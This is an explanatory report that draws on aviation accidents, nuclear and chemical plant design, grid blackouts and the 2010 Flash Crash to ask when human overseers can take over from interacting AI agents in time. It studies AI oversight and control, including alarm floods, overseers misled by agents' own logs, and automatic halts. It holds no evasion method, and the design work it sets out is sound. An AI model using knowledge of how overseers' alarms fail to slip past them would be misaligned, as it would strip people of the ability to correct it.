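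The crew had practised for unreliable speed readings, but in very different circumstances. In the simulator exercise, the fault came shortly after take-off, the controls stayed in their normal mode and no alarm sounded. The BEA thinks this may explain why the crew never connected what they saw with the procedure they had learned.

### The captain who came back

Calling the captain was also an escalation to a more experienced person. He had flown almost 11,000 hours, more than the two co-pilots combined. He was back in the cockpit about 52 seconds after his colleague started calling him, which is an excellent response time by the standards of most organisations.

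The captain still arrived too late. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, close to the altitude where he had left it, but it was falling fast with its nose up, and he had not seen how it got there. One co-pilot told him that they had lost control and tried everything. According to the BEA, he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events, but the situation was too urgent. The stall warning kept starting and stopping, and he never identified the stall.

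He had 166 seconds left before the aircraft hit the sea. The BEA considers that, by then, only a purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered control, so he may have needed to diagnose the problem almost at once. His handover time included both the time he took to arrive and the time he needed to get an accurate account of the situation from the people and displays in the cockpit, which he never got.

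The roles in the cockpit were also unclear. The captain had not formally named a deputy, but had implicitly left the less experienced co-pilot in charge. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced co-pilot took the lead, though nobody said so. At one point he took over the controls, and his colleague took them back almost immediately without saying anything. Air France trained co-pilots in teamwork, but not specifically to stand in for a captain.

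### The pilot that designers had in mind

Before the accident, Air France, Airbus and the authorities knew that ice crystals could block speed probes. Air France had decided to replace the probes on its long-haul Airbus fleet, and the first new ones arrived six days before the crash. But they all thought the procedure for pilots controlled the risk in the meantime. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to use that procedure. Because those flights had ended safely, nobody had treated this as a warning that the human safeguard might not work.

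In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. Airways reports that the court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing earlier with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), the court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and both said they would appeal.

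Regulators had meanwhile approved Boeing's 737 MAX on the basis of doubtful assumptions about its pilots. A software function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the crew. It did so wrongly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total, as Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'* recounts.

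When Boeing assessed the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation, it made assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the NTSB, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the two crews had not reacted as Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assumed they would, and had faced several alarms and alerts at once.

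Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but Air101 (2019) reports that the tests did not cover all the alerts that could accompany the failure. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that FAA guidance allowed this kind of assumption but gave no clear direction on multiple alerts.

Other alerts can delay a pilot in finding the one that points to the remedy. Suppose a pilot needs four seconds to identify and interpret each alert. If there is only one, the pilot understands the problem after four seconds. If five go off together and only one points to the remedy, a pilot who checks them in random order will reach it third on average and understand it after 12 seconds. A simulator test with a single alert would not measure this eight-second delay.

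The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess its assumptions about how pilots would act, taking multiple alerts into account. It also called for changes to design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as the manufacturer assumed, and for similar checks on most other passenger aircraft (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The NTSB published its report before the accident investigations had finished and did not analyse the pilots' actions. The report therefore shows that the assumptions were poor, but not how much better the crews would have done with fewer or clearer alerts.

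### A badly damaged aircraft that kept flying

On November 4, 2010, one of the four engines on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Debris significantly damaged the aircraft's structure and systems, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

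The crew faced more messages than most pilots see in years. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* cites other reports of over 50. The messages concerned two of the remaining engines, the hydraulics, electrical power, brakes, fuel, flight controls and the aircraft's centre of gravity. Like the crew of Flight 447, the pilots had lost automatic thrust and some of the protections built into the controls.

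This aircraft was in far worse mechanical condition than Flight 447, but its pilots kept it under control and had time to investigate. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that air traffic control cleared them to fly a holding pattern east of the airport, where they worked through the procedures for each message. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage, and passengers pointed out things they had seen through the windows. He found a trail of leaking fuel about half a metre wide. The crew then returned to Singapore and landed safely.

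At one minute per message, 50 messages take 50 minutes, more than 11 times as long as Flight 447 stayed in the air after its autopilot disconnected. Hardly any crew could have worked through them in four minutes. The holding pattern gave the crew enough time to find out which systems still worked. A safe state is a condition in which a system can wait without causing further harm. The holding pattern was an imperfect one, because the aircraft was leaking fuel and had to land before it ran out.

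The second officer's trip also gave the crew information that did not depend on the damaged systems. An overseer of AI agents might check a bank balance or telephone a customer instead of relying on the agents' log. Both checks take time and require someone who is free to do them.

### When one remedy expires before another

On January 15, 2009, a flock of birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 soon after take-off from New York's LaGuardia Airport. The crew had hardly any time to investigate. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. The takeover had little to do with automation, but investigators later tested how much the outcome depended on a quick decision.

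Investigators recreated Sullenberger's flight in simulators at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse. CBS News' *NTSB* reports that the aircraft could barely have made it back to LaGuardia if he had turned round immediately after the bird strike. HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* points out that he would have had to decide with little or no time to assess the situation. Turning back is a poor choice when it works only if done at once and the pilot still has to find out whether an engine will restart.

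The NTSB's full report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), covers the accident and the water landing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of survival, and credited the crew's decisions and teamwork.

The crew had several remedies with different deadlines. The chance to return to LaGuardia had probably passed before they could have known they needed it, but the river remained an option for longer. Overseers of AI agents may also have to give up the best remedy for a slower one that still works. If an agent has ordered 10,000 books by mistake, the cheapest solution may be to cancel within a minute. An overseer who arrives after three minutes should stop the payment or refuse the delivery rather than spend another two trying to cancel.

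The time available and the type of fault, as well as teamwork, help explain why these two flights ended well and Flight 447 did not. The Qantas crew had much more time, and Sullenberger's problem was easier to recognise because both engines had lost almost all their thrust. The co-pilots of Flight 447 faced a small, hidden fault and were poorly prepared for it. Their confused roles probably made the diagnosis harder, but even a well-organised crew would have needed to recognise the stall within a minute or two.

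### Two sound instructions that caused a collision

The closest aviation parallel to a crisis among interacting AI agents is the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on July 1, 2002. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft met at night at 36,000 feet. All 71 people on board died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation authority.

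Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft nearby. If two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange data and coordinate commands for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then carry out the manoeuvres themselves.

An air traffic controller had also noticed the danger, but late, and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had instructed.

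The BFU reconstruction of the last minute shows that the Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One pilot reported the system's "climb" instruction, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They had only seconds to decide which instruction to follow.

Either plan could have worked by itself. Suppose both aircraft start at the same height, and any that climbs or descends does so at 1,500 feet a minute.

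| Boeing | Tupolev | Vertical gap after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, as TCAS commands | Climbs, as TCAS commands | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | Descends, as the controller instructs | 750 feet |
| Descends, as TCAS commands | Descends, as the controller instructs | 0 feet |

The real aircraft did not move this evenly, but they collided at 34,890 feet, more than 1,000 feet below their original height.

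The controller's instruction was reasonable for the situation as he understood it, but he did not know what TCAS had commanded. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Tupolev's crew had not told him about their command to climb. The Boeing's crew reported their descent only after they had started it. According to Code7700, a pilot's website, the controller was working at two screens, with his telephones out of order and some of his radar and warning systems switched off without his knowledge.

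The controller's intervention therefore made the situation worse than if the controller had said nothing and both crews had obeyed TCAS. The same can happen when an overseer overrides one of two agents that are already correcting a problem together. For example, if one agent is selling to bring a price down and another has stopped buying for the same reason, an overseer who sees only the falling price may order the first agent to buy. Overseers need up-to-date information about what the agents are already doing to intervene well.

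### Why the system outranks the controller

Before the collision, the rules did not make it clear enough which instruction pilots should follow. In its report, quoted by FlightGlobal, the BFU argued that clear instructions were essential because TCAS allows for no response to its commands except following them. The manoeuvre chosen for one aircraft is safe only if the other crew also follows its own TCAS unit, so a pilot who uses personal judgment instead makes the other aircraft's manoeuvre unsafe too.

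Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, says that a TCAS command takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. According to Code7700, American pilots already followed TCAS when it conflicted with the controller before the accident, and the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that pilots should do so.

The rule reverses the usual idea that a person should be able to overrule a machine. It makes sense here because TCAS has current information about both aircraft and can coordinate them in seconds, while a controller has to understand the conflict, speak to each crew and wait for them to act. Outside the last few seconds before a possible collision, the controller still directs traffic, because there is time to make a plan and tell everyone about it.

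This is hard to copy among AI agents with different owners. TCAS units work together because they follow a common standard, and their commands are simple enough for two crews to carry out immediately. The two booksellers' programs had no such standard. An owner who told one program to always obey its automatic safeguard could not be sure that the other program's safeguard was compatible.

### When there is no time to call the pilot

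TCAS still depends on a pilot to carry out its commands, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US F-16 fighter acts by itself. It takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies a recovery and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command describes a student who passed out from the forces of a hard manoeuvre and had less than four seconds to live. The system rolled the aircraft upright, climbed steeply and levelled off.

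An alarm would not have helped an unconscious pilot, and most people who are awake could not respond to one in the time left when Auto GCAS acts. The system continually calculates the time to a possible impact and starts a recovery when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average.

The designers chose such a late moment to avoid interrupting low flying that a pilot had under control. In flight tests, pilots did not want to get closer to the ground than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so if an aircraft gets closer than that, the pilot probably did not intend it. Time to impact is also a better trigger than altitude, because a fighter in a steep, fast dive can be too low to recover at a height that is safe in level flight.

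*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* even ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Pilots have good reason to distrust software that takes the controls unnecessarily, so the designers accept that the system may fail to save some aircraft.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a total of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system. The laboratory also says that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. If both figures hold, it could prevent roughly 74% of F-16 fatalities.

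Auto GCAS hands over control much better than Flight 447's autopilot did. The autopilot disconnected when the fault occurred, so the crew had to stabilise the aircraft and diagnose the problem at the same time. Auto GCAS removes the immediate danger first, so the pilot gets back an aircraft that is flying level and clear of the ground.

It can do so because the right manoeuvre is nearly always to roll upright and pull up, and because the ground stays still while the aircraft recovers. Other AI agents, however, may respond to an emergency action, for example by buying up everything that a halted competitor has stopped buying. Software that stops one agent may therefore still leave its overseer with a crisis.

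## How do nuclear and chemical plants decide what to leave to an operator?

The designers of Auto GCAS left the last second or so before impact to software because hardly any pilot could react in that time. Before a plant starts up, nuclear and chemical engineers make the same kind of choice for every serious fault they can foresee. They estimate how soon the fault would cause harm if nobody stepped in and how long an operator would need to prevent it, and they rely on the operator only if there is time to spare.

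Chemical engineers call the first figure the process safety time. It runs from the fault to the accident that would follow if no safeguard worked. It is similar to the time budget but starts earlier, because a fault can develop for a while before anyone can detect it.

Suppose a valve sticks open and the liquid in a tank rises 2 centimetres a minute, starting 60 centimetres below the rim. The tank will overflow in 30 minutes, which is the process safety time. The alarm sounds after 10 minutes, and liquid already in the pipe will keep the level rising for 2 minutes after the operator shuts off the supply. That leaves the operator 18 minutes to respond. If they need 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 6 to find the cause and 4 to walk to another valve and close it, they finish with 5 minutes to spare.

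If the level rises by 5 centimetres a minute, the same operator has only 6 minutes, which is too little time to stop the tank overflowing. The engineers can set the alarm lower, buy a bigger tank or install an automatic shut-off, but they can't fix the problem by telling the operator to hurry.

### Half an hour without an operator

Nuclear regulators apply this reasoning with a wide margin. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a plant's safety systems to keep it within safe limits for about 30 minutes without human help, according to its guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*. The designer may not count on anybody to start, adjust or switch off a safety system during that time, which begins when the instruments indicate that the plant needs protection.

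Operators may act sooner, and a good crew often will. But the designer has to show that the plant is safe even if they do nothing, so the rule keeps the plant safe with the slowest crew as well as the average one.

In 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the search for a time criterion. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, some plants then depended on operators after a pipe break. Emergency pumps first injected water from a tank, and before the tank ran dry, an operator had to switch the pumps to recirculating the water that had collected inside the reactor building.

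The time operators had to make the switch depended on the size of the break. Suppose the tank holds 1,200 cubic metres, and a small break requires 10 cubic metres a minute while a large one requires 60. The operators would have two hours after the small break and 20 minutes after the large one. A designer who has to allow them 30 minutes could leave the switch to an operator after the small break but would have to automate it for the large one.

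The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) explains how to determine the minimum time designers must allow for an operator's action. If an event leaves less time than that, an automatic system has to act or the engineers have to change the design. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, describes the criteria as simple rules for the early stages of design, with conservative margins.

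The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track these times. Tracking is useful because a new valve or a longer procedure can make an old estimate wrong.

A 30-minute rule would exclude human overseers from most fast loops among AI agents. With the booksellers' growth factor and a budget of 19.4 rounds, a designer could count on an overseer only if each round lasted more than about 93 seconds.

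### One failure in ten

Chemical companies also put a number on how often the operator will fail. In layer of protection analysis, engineers list the safeguards between a fault and an accident and estimate how often each one fails when needed. Then

accident frequency = fault frequency × the failure probabilities of all the layers multiplied together

By convention, an operator who responds to an alarm fails about one time in ten. Suppose the tank's valve sticks once in ten years, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an overflow is

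0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one in 10,000 years. Without the operator, it would be one in 1,000 years. The operator thus makes the plant ten times safer, and the shut-off makes it a hundred times safer.

Engineers may count the operator as a layer of protection only if the operator has a clear alarm, a known response and a minimum time to carry it out, often ten minutes or more. The layer must also be independent of the fault and of the other layers. If a tank overfills because its level sensor is broken, an alarm that uses the same sensor won't sound. Two alarms in the same control room also don't reduce the failure rate to one in a hundred, because an operator who is away from the desk misses both.

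By this standard, an overseer alerted only by the agents' own reports would get no credit, because whatever misleads the agents may also prevent the alert.

The one-in-ten figure is a planning convention that assumes the operator takes alarms seriously. When most alarms are false, people may do far worse, as did the students who ignored most of their alarms.

### A curve based on judgment

The best-known estimates of how the failure rate falls with time come from the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983), which Sandia National Laboratories prepared for US regulators. Its time-reliability curve gives the chance that a control room crew has still not diagnosed a problem at a given time after a clear warning signal.

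| Time since the signal | Estimated chance that the crew has not diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

These figures cover only diagnosis. Analysts add a separate estimate for the chance that the crew makes a mistake when carrying out the remedy.

Between 10 and 30 minutes, the chance of failure after t minutes is 10^(−t/10), so every extra ten minutes makes failure ten times less likely. After 30 minutes, the chance falls more slowly. If it kept falling at the same rate, it would reach one in a million after an hour.

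If the signal for a second fault comes at nearly the same time as the first, the handbook shifts the curve ten minutes later for the second fault. After 20 minutes, the crew therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of having missed the second fault, instead of 1 in 100.

Nobody measured these probabilities in real emergencies. A crew doing one realistic emergency drill a month would need more than 800 years to complete 10,000 drills, and would be expected to fail only one of them. In a 2006 evaluation of methods for estimating human error, the NRC describes the curve as based on expert judgment. Swain and Guttmann say their estimate for 30 minutes could be ten times too high or too low, and their estimate for an hour could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

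The NRC's evaluation also criticises the use of a single curve for all conditions, with few ways to adjust it. A crew facing a familiar fault with a clear display gets nearly the same estimate as one facing a confusing fault with a poor display. A 2020 presentation by the consultancy Jensen Hughes calls the curve wildly speculative and says the handbook itself acknowledges this.

Analysts still use the handbook's curve. In *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, Kancev and Hausherr (2025) tested how much the choice of method matters at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, where they work. For 25 emergency operator actions, they replaced the curve with a method that ideally uses times from the plant's own simulator.

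The newer method starts from the median time that crews need, T, and a measure of how much crews differ, σ. The chance that a crew has not responded after t minutes is

1 − Φ(ln(t / T) / σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the median is 5 minutes, σ is 0.7 and the crew has 20 minutes. The chance of failure is about 2.4%. If the median is 10 minutes, it rises to 16%, whereas the handbook's curve gives 1% in both cases.

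Analysts can adjust the median for experience, stress and the quality of the controls. One of the 25 actions had a nominal median of 60 minutes. Analysts multiplied this by 1.28 for a heavy workload and by 1.44 for mediocre displays and controls, which raised it to about 111 minutes. The action's estimated failure rate, including mistakes in carrying it out, rose from 0.45% under the old method to 5.3% under the new one. For another action, the estimate fell from 1.4% to 0.34%.

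The estimated frequency of core damage fell by about a third, although neither the plant nor its crews had changed. Kancev and Hausherr don't show which method is more accurate, and they relied on their own ratings of stress and experience. But if two accepted methods can differ more than tenfold on the same action, a precise failure rate for overseeing AI agents, a much newer job, would deserve little trust.

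The newer method also has a weakness. Kancev and Hausherr point out that it essentially assumes a crew will reach the right diagnosis given enough time.

### Three Mile Island

That assumption failed in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Around 4 a.m., pumps stopped supplying the water that removed heat from the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure, as it should, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape.

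A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. When the light went out, the operators assumed that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, concluded that the system had too much water and sharply reduced the flow within about five minutes. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident.

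Somebody closed a backup valve about two hours and twenty minutes after the accident began, at the suggestion of a supervisor who had recently arrived. By then, the core was severely damaged, and about half of it melted.

The accident shows how a crew can fail even with plenty of time, though one accident can't refute the handbook's curve, which puts the chance of missing a diagnosis for an hour at 1 in 10,000. The operators had made a wrong diagnosis, and the misleading light and water level supported it, so more time with the same instruments did not help much. Someone with no stake in the first explanation did better, and the captain of Flight 447 might have too if he had also had two hours.

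The accident also shows the limits of automatic shutdown. A reactor keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down, so it is safe only while something keeps cooling it. The automatic systems had started cooling the reactor, and the operators unintentionally worked against them. Even if a design doesn't rely on operators for the first half hour, the designer must therefore consider what they might switch off.

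### Too many alarms to read

One fault in a plant can set off many alarms. If a pump stops, the flow drops, then the pressure, then the level in the next tank, and each has its own alarm. An alarm flood is a burst of alarms too fast for the operator to handle. At Three Mile Island, each alarm was accurate, but together they made the cause of the accident harder to find.

A flood of alarms contributed to the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on July 24, 1994. An electrical storm disturbed the refinery that morning. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel with no way out. About five hours after the storm, a pipe to the flare broke and around 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

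The operators had hours to find the shut valve. Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that they had faced too many badly prioritised alarms and that the displays did not help them understand what was happening. They kept treating the symptoms, and they had no single overview screen to show them that more was flowing into part of the plant than out of it.

After such accidents, industry bodies set limits on how many alarms an operator should get. EEMUA 191, a guide that the British Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association first published in 1999, distinguishes between normal operation and the aftermath of a major upset.

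| Situation | Number of alarms | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First 10 minutes of an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes of an upset | More than 100 | Operator very likely to give up on the alarm system |

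ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, says an alarm flood begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes. That leaves less than a minute for each alarm, and according to the handbook's curve, no operator can diagnose a problem in a minute.

Alarms can meet these limits and still not be worth reading. The detector that raised 110 alerts a day about AI agents averaged one every 13 minutes, which would meet the limit for normal operation, but ten out of eleven were false. If the same 110 alerts came within ten minutes of a shared disruption, they would put the overseer in the worst category.

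Plants reduce alarm floods mainly by removing alarms. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must require a response from the operator, so a message that needs none should go elsewhere. Software can also suppress the alarms that a known fault will cause. When a pump stops, the software might show the pump alarm and hide the low-flow alarm. But a leak also causes low flow, so hiding that alarm could hide a leak. Designing alarms for AI agents would be harder, because designers may not know in advance which agents will affect each other, whereas refinery engineers can map the pipes.

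### The alarm that nobody knew was broken

An operator can also get too few alarms. On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power in a blackout that began in Ohio. The US-Canada task force that investigated it found that the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had failed at 2:14 p.m. The operators did not realise the software had failed, and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

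Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies phoned to report problems, but the operators had no alarms that matched the reports and were slow to believe them. The company's computer staff restarted the failed servers but didn't find out that the alarms still weren't working.

A fourth major line disconnected just before 4:06, and the failure then spread too fast for anybody to stop. Seven minutes later, most of the blackout had happened. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the blackout. That would have been an unpleasant decision, but the operators had an hour to make it after the first of those lines failed.

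Calling a person could have worked in this crisis if the alarms had been working, because the crisis developed slowly at first and had a known remedy, and the operators had the authority to act. Escalation failed at its first step, detection. Bainbridge had warned twenty years earlier that somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. A simple fix is for the alarm system to send a regular signal that it is running, with a separate device that sounds if the signal stops.

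### Twenty-two seconds in Spain

Operators had far less time in the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. A briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, times the final sequence of events to the second (*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds details from the panel's 472-page report.

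| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 megawatts start to disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
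| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The generators lost synchronism 22 seconds after the transformer disconnected. Even counting from the start of the voltage rise, an operator had only 79 seconds to act, one second less than the hypothetical overseer of AI agents needed to take over.

The cause was a feedback loop. Voltage on a power line depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, but many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When they produced less, they absorbed less, and voltage rose. High voltage then made other generators disconnect to protect themselves. Those generators stopped absorbing reactive power, and voltage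 rose further.

Each generator was protecting its own equipment, much as each bookseller's program had followed its own pricing rule. But some settings were also faulty. The panel found that some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped by absorbing reactive power. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them only minutes earlier, when swings in the grid pulled the voltage too low. Reconnecting them required a decision and manual switching, and the operators ran out of time.

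Between 12:03 and 12:22, power on the European grid had oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France responded sensibly by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. In a coupled system, a correct response to one problem can use up the safety margin for the next. The same may well happen with many interacting AI agents.

Bialek (2026) says in a presentation on the blackout that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. If so, the operators' best chance to help came before 12:32, when they could still have prepared more equipment to absorb reactive power. The panel's simulations also suggest that a larger reserve of such equipment could have prevented the cascade.

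Slow human responses were only part of the problem. Bialek notes that some automatic transformers also responded slowly, because designers build in delays to avoid unnecessary switching. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, states that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds. The European system for classifying grid incidents counts a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the grid did not qualify.

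### Automatic protection can prepare for the wrong emergency

Spain and Portugal also had automatic defences, which worked as designed. They disconnect some customers when the grid's frequency falls, usually because demand exceeds generation. In this blackout, the frequency fell only after the overvoltage had disconnected many generators. Disconnecting customers could not stop the collapse, and it tends to raise voltage further because lightly loaded lines run at a higher voltage.

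Slowing the collapse with more inertia would not have been enough either. Inertia comes from heavy spinning generators and makes a grid's frequency change more slowly. The panel's simulations showed that more of it would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe, though many people blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) also rejects lack of inertia and too much renewable energy as causes.

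The panel recommends that shunt reactors switch automatically, that generators adjust the reactive power they absorb according to the voltage, and that defence plans cover rapid voltage changes. All three measures would act within seconds, without waiting for an operator to notice the problem.

Similarly, a price limit that pauses trading would not stop a loop in which AI agents keep prices steady but order far too much stock. The best argument for keeping a human overseer is that a person can recognise an emergency that nobody prepared for, although that ability was of little use in the last 22 seconds in Spain.

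### Why people restart what machines have stopped

Despite these failures, plants and grids generally let automatic protection act first and leave recovery to people. Shutting down a reactor or closing a tank's inlet is usually the right first step whatever the cause, so a machine can do it without a diagnosis. Restarting is harder to plan in advance because the right steps depend on what broke, and a mistake can trigger the fault again.

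A needless shutdown usually does less harm than a missed one, but stopping as a precaution works less well when other systems depend on the one that stops. A generator protects itself by disconnecting, but this makes the rest of the grid harder to run. The panel therefore wants small solar plants to stay connected through short voltage spikes, accepting slightly more risk to each plant to protect the grid. Similarly, if several companies set their trading agents to halt at the same loss, the first to halt may push prices far enough to halt the others.

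After the collapse in Spain and Portugal, people had hours to work. They restarted some power plants without outside electricity and brought in power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to restart regions in isolation failed, including in Galicia and Andalucía, and engineers had to reconnect those areas from their neighbours. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. Spain's transmission network was back at about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after the collapse, which had taken less than 90 seconds.

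Much of that work was people in different companies agreeing on what to switch on next. Power Magazine reports that some telephone systems at local network companies and power plants failed, which slowed the work. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of voice communication that works without the public network, and joint restoration exercises at least every three years.

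## When did people stop runaway trading programs, and when were they too late?

Financial markets resemble a group of AI agents with different owners, because rival firms' programs react to each other's orders within milliseconds and one program's sale can set off others. Exchanges record every order, so investigators can reconstruct a crisis about as precisely as grid engineers can. In the two best-documented errors at single firms, people with the authority to stop the program were at their desks, but they took about 14 minutes to stop it in one case and 45 in the other. In the Flash Crash of 2010, software stopped the steepest fall before anyone could have decided to intervene.

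### Five seconds without trading

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes their final findings from September 2010, which begin with one large sale.

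At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so selling it protected the fund company against a fall in the shares it owned. Earlier that year, the company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, partly by hand. This time it left the selling to a program, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in about 20 minutes.

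High volume does not always mean that a market can absorb more sales. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon resold the contracts, often to each other, which raised the volume and made the fund company's program sell faster.

In a simplified version of this loop, each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, which makes the program sell another 0.09k contracts in the next minute. If k is 5, that is 0.45 contracts, and the effect dies out. If k is above about 11, the program's own sales alone make it sell faster and faster, much as the booksellers' programs kept raising each other's prices.

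Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell 1.7% in those 15 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the regulators' findings.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The software checks for chain reactions among stop orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. If filling the next few stop orders would push the price outside a preset range, the software pauses trading first. When trading resumed, there was less pressure to sell and more interest in buying. The price steadied and then rose.

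The pause lasted five seconds, less than twice the average driver's takeover time, so hardly anybody could have used it to think. Traders and their programs could still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange didn't match any. Programs that react to trades had nothing new to react to, so contracts stopped circulating. Buy orders, which had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, could build up again before the next sale used them up.

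The pause didn't remove the original cause. FOW notes that the fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market. A single recovery can't prove the pause was responsible, because such low prices might have attracted buyers anyway, but the timing is strong evidence that it helped.

According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it could be too short after major news. On May 6, no single piece of news explained such a fast fall, so buyers mostly needed a chance to return. After a declaration of war, people would need much longer to work out what a share was worth.

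### When every firm calls its own staff

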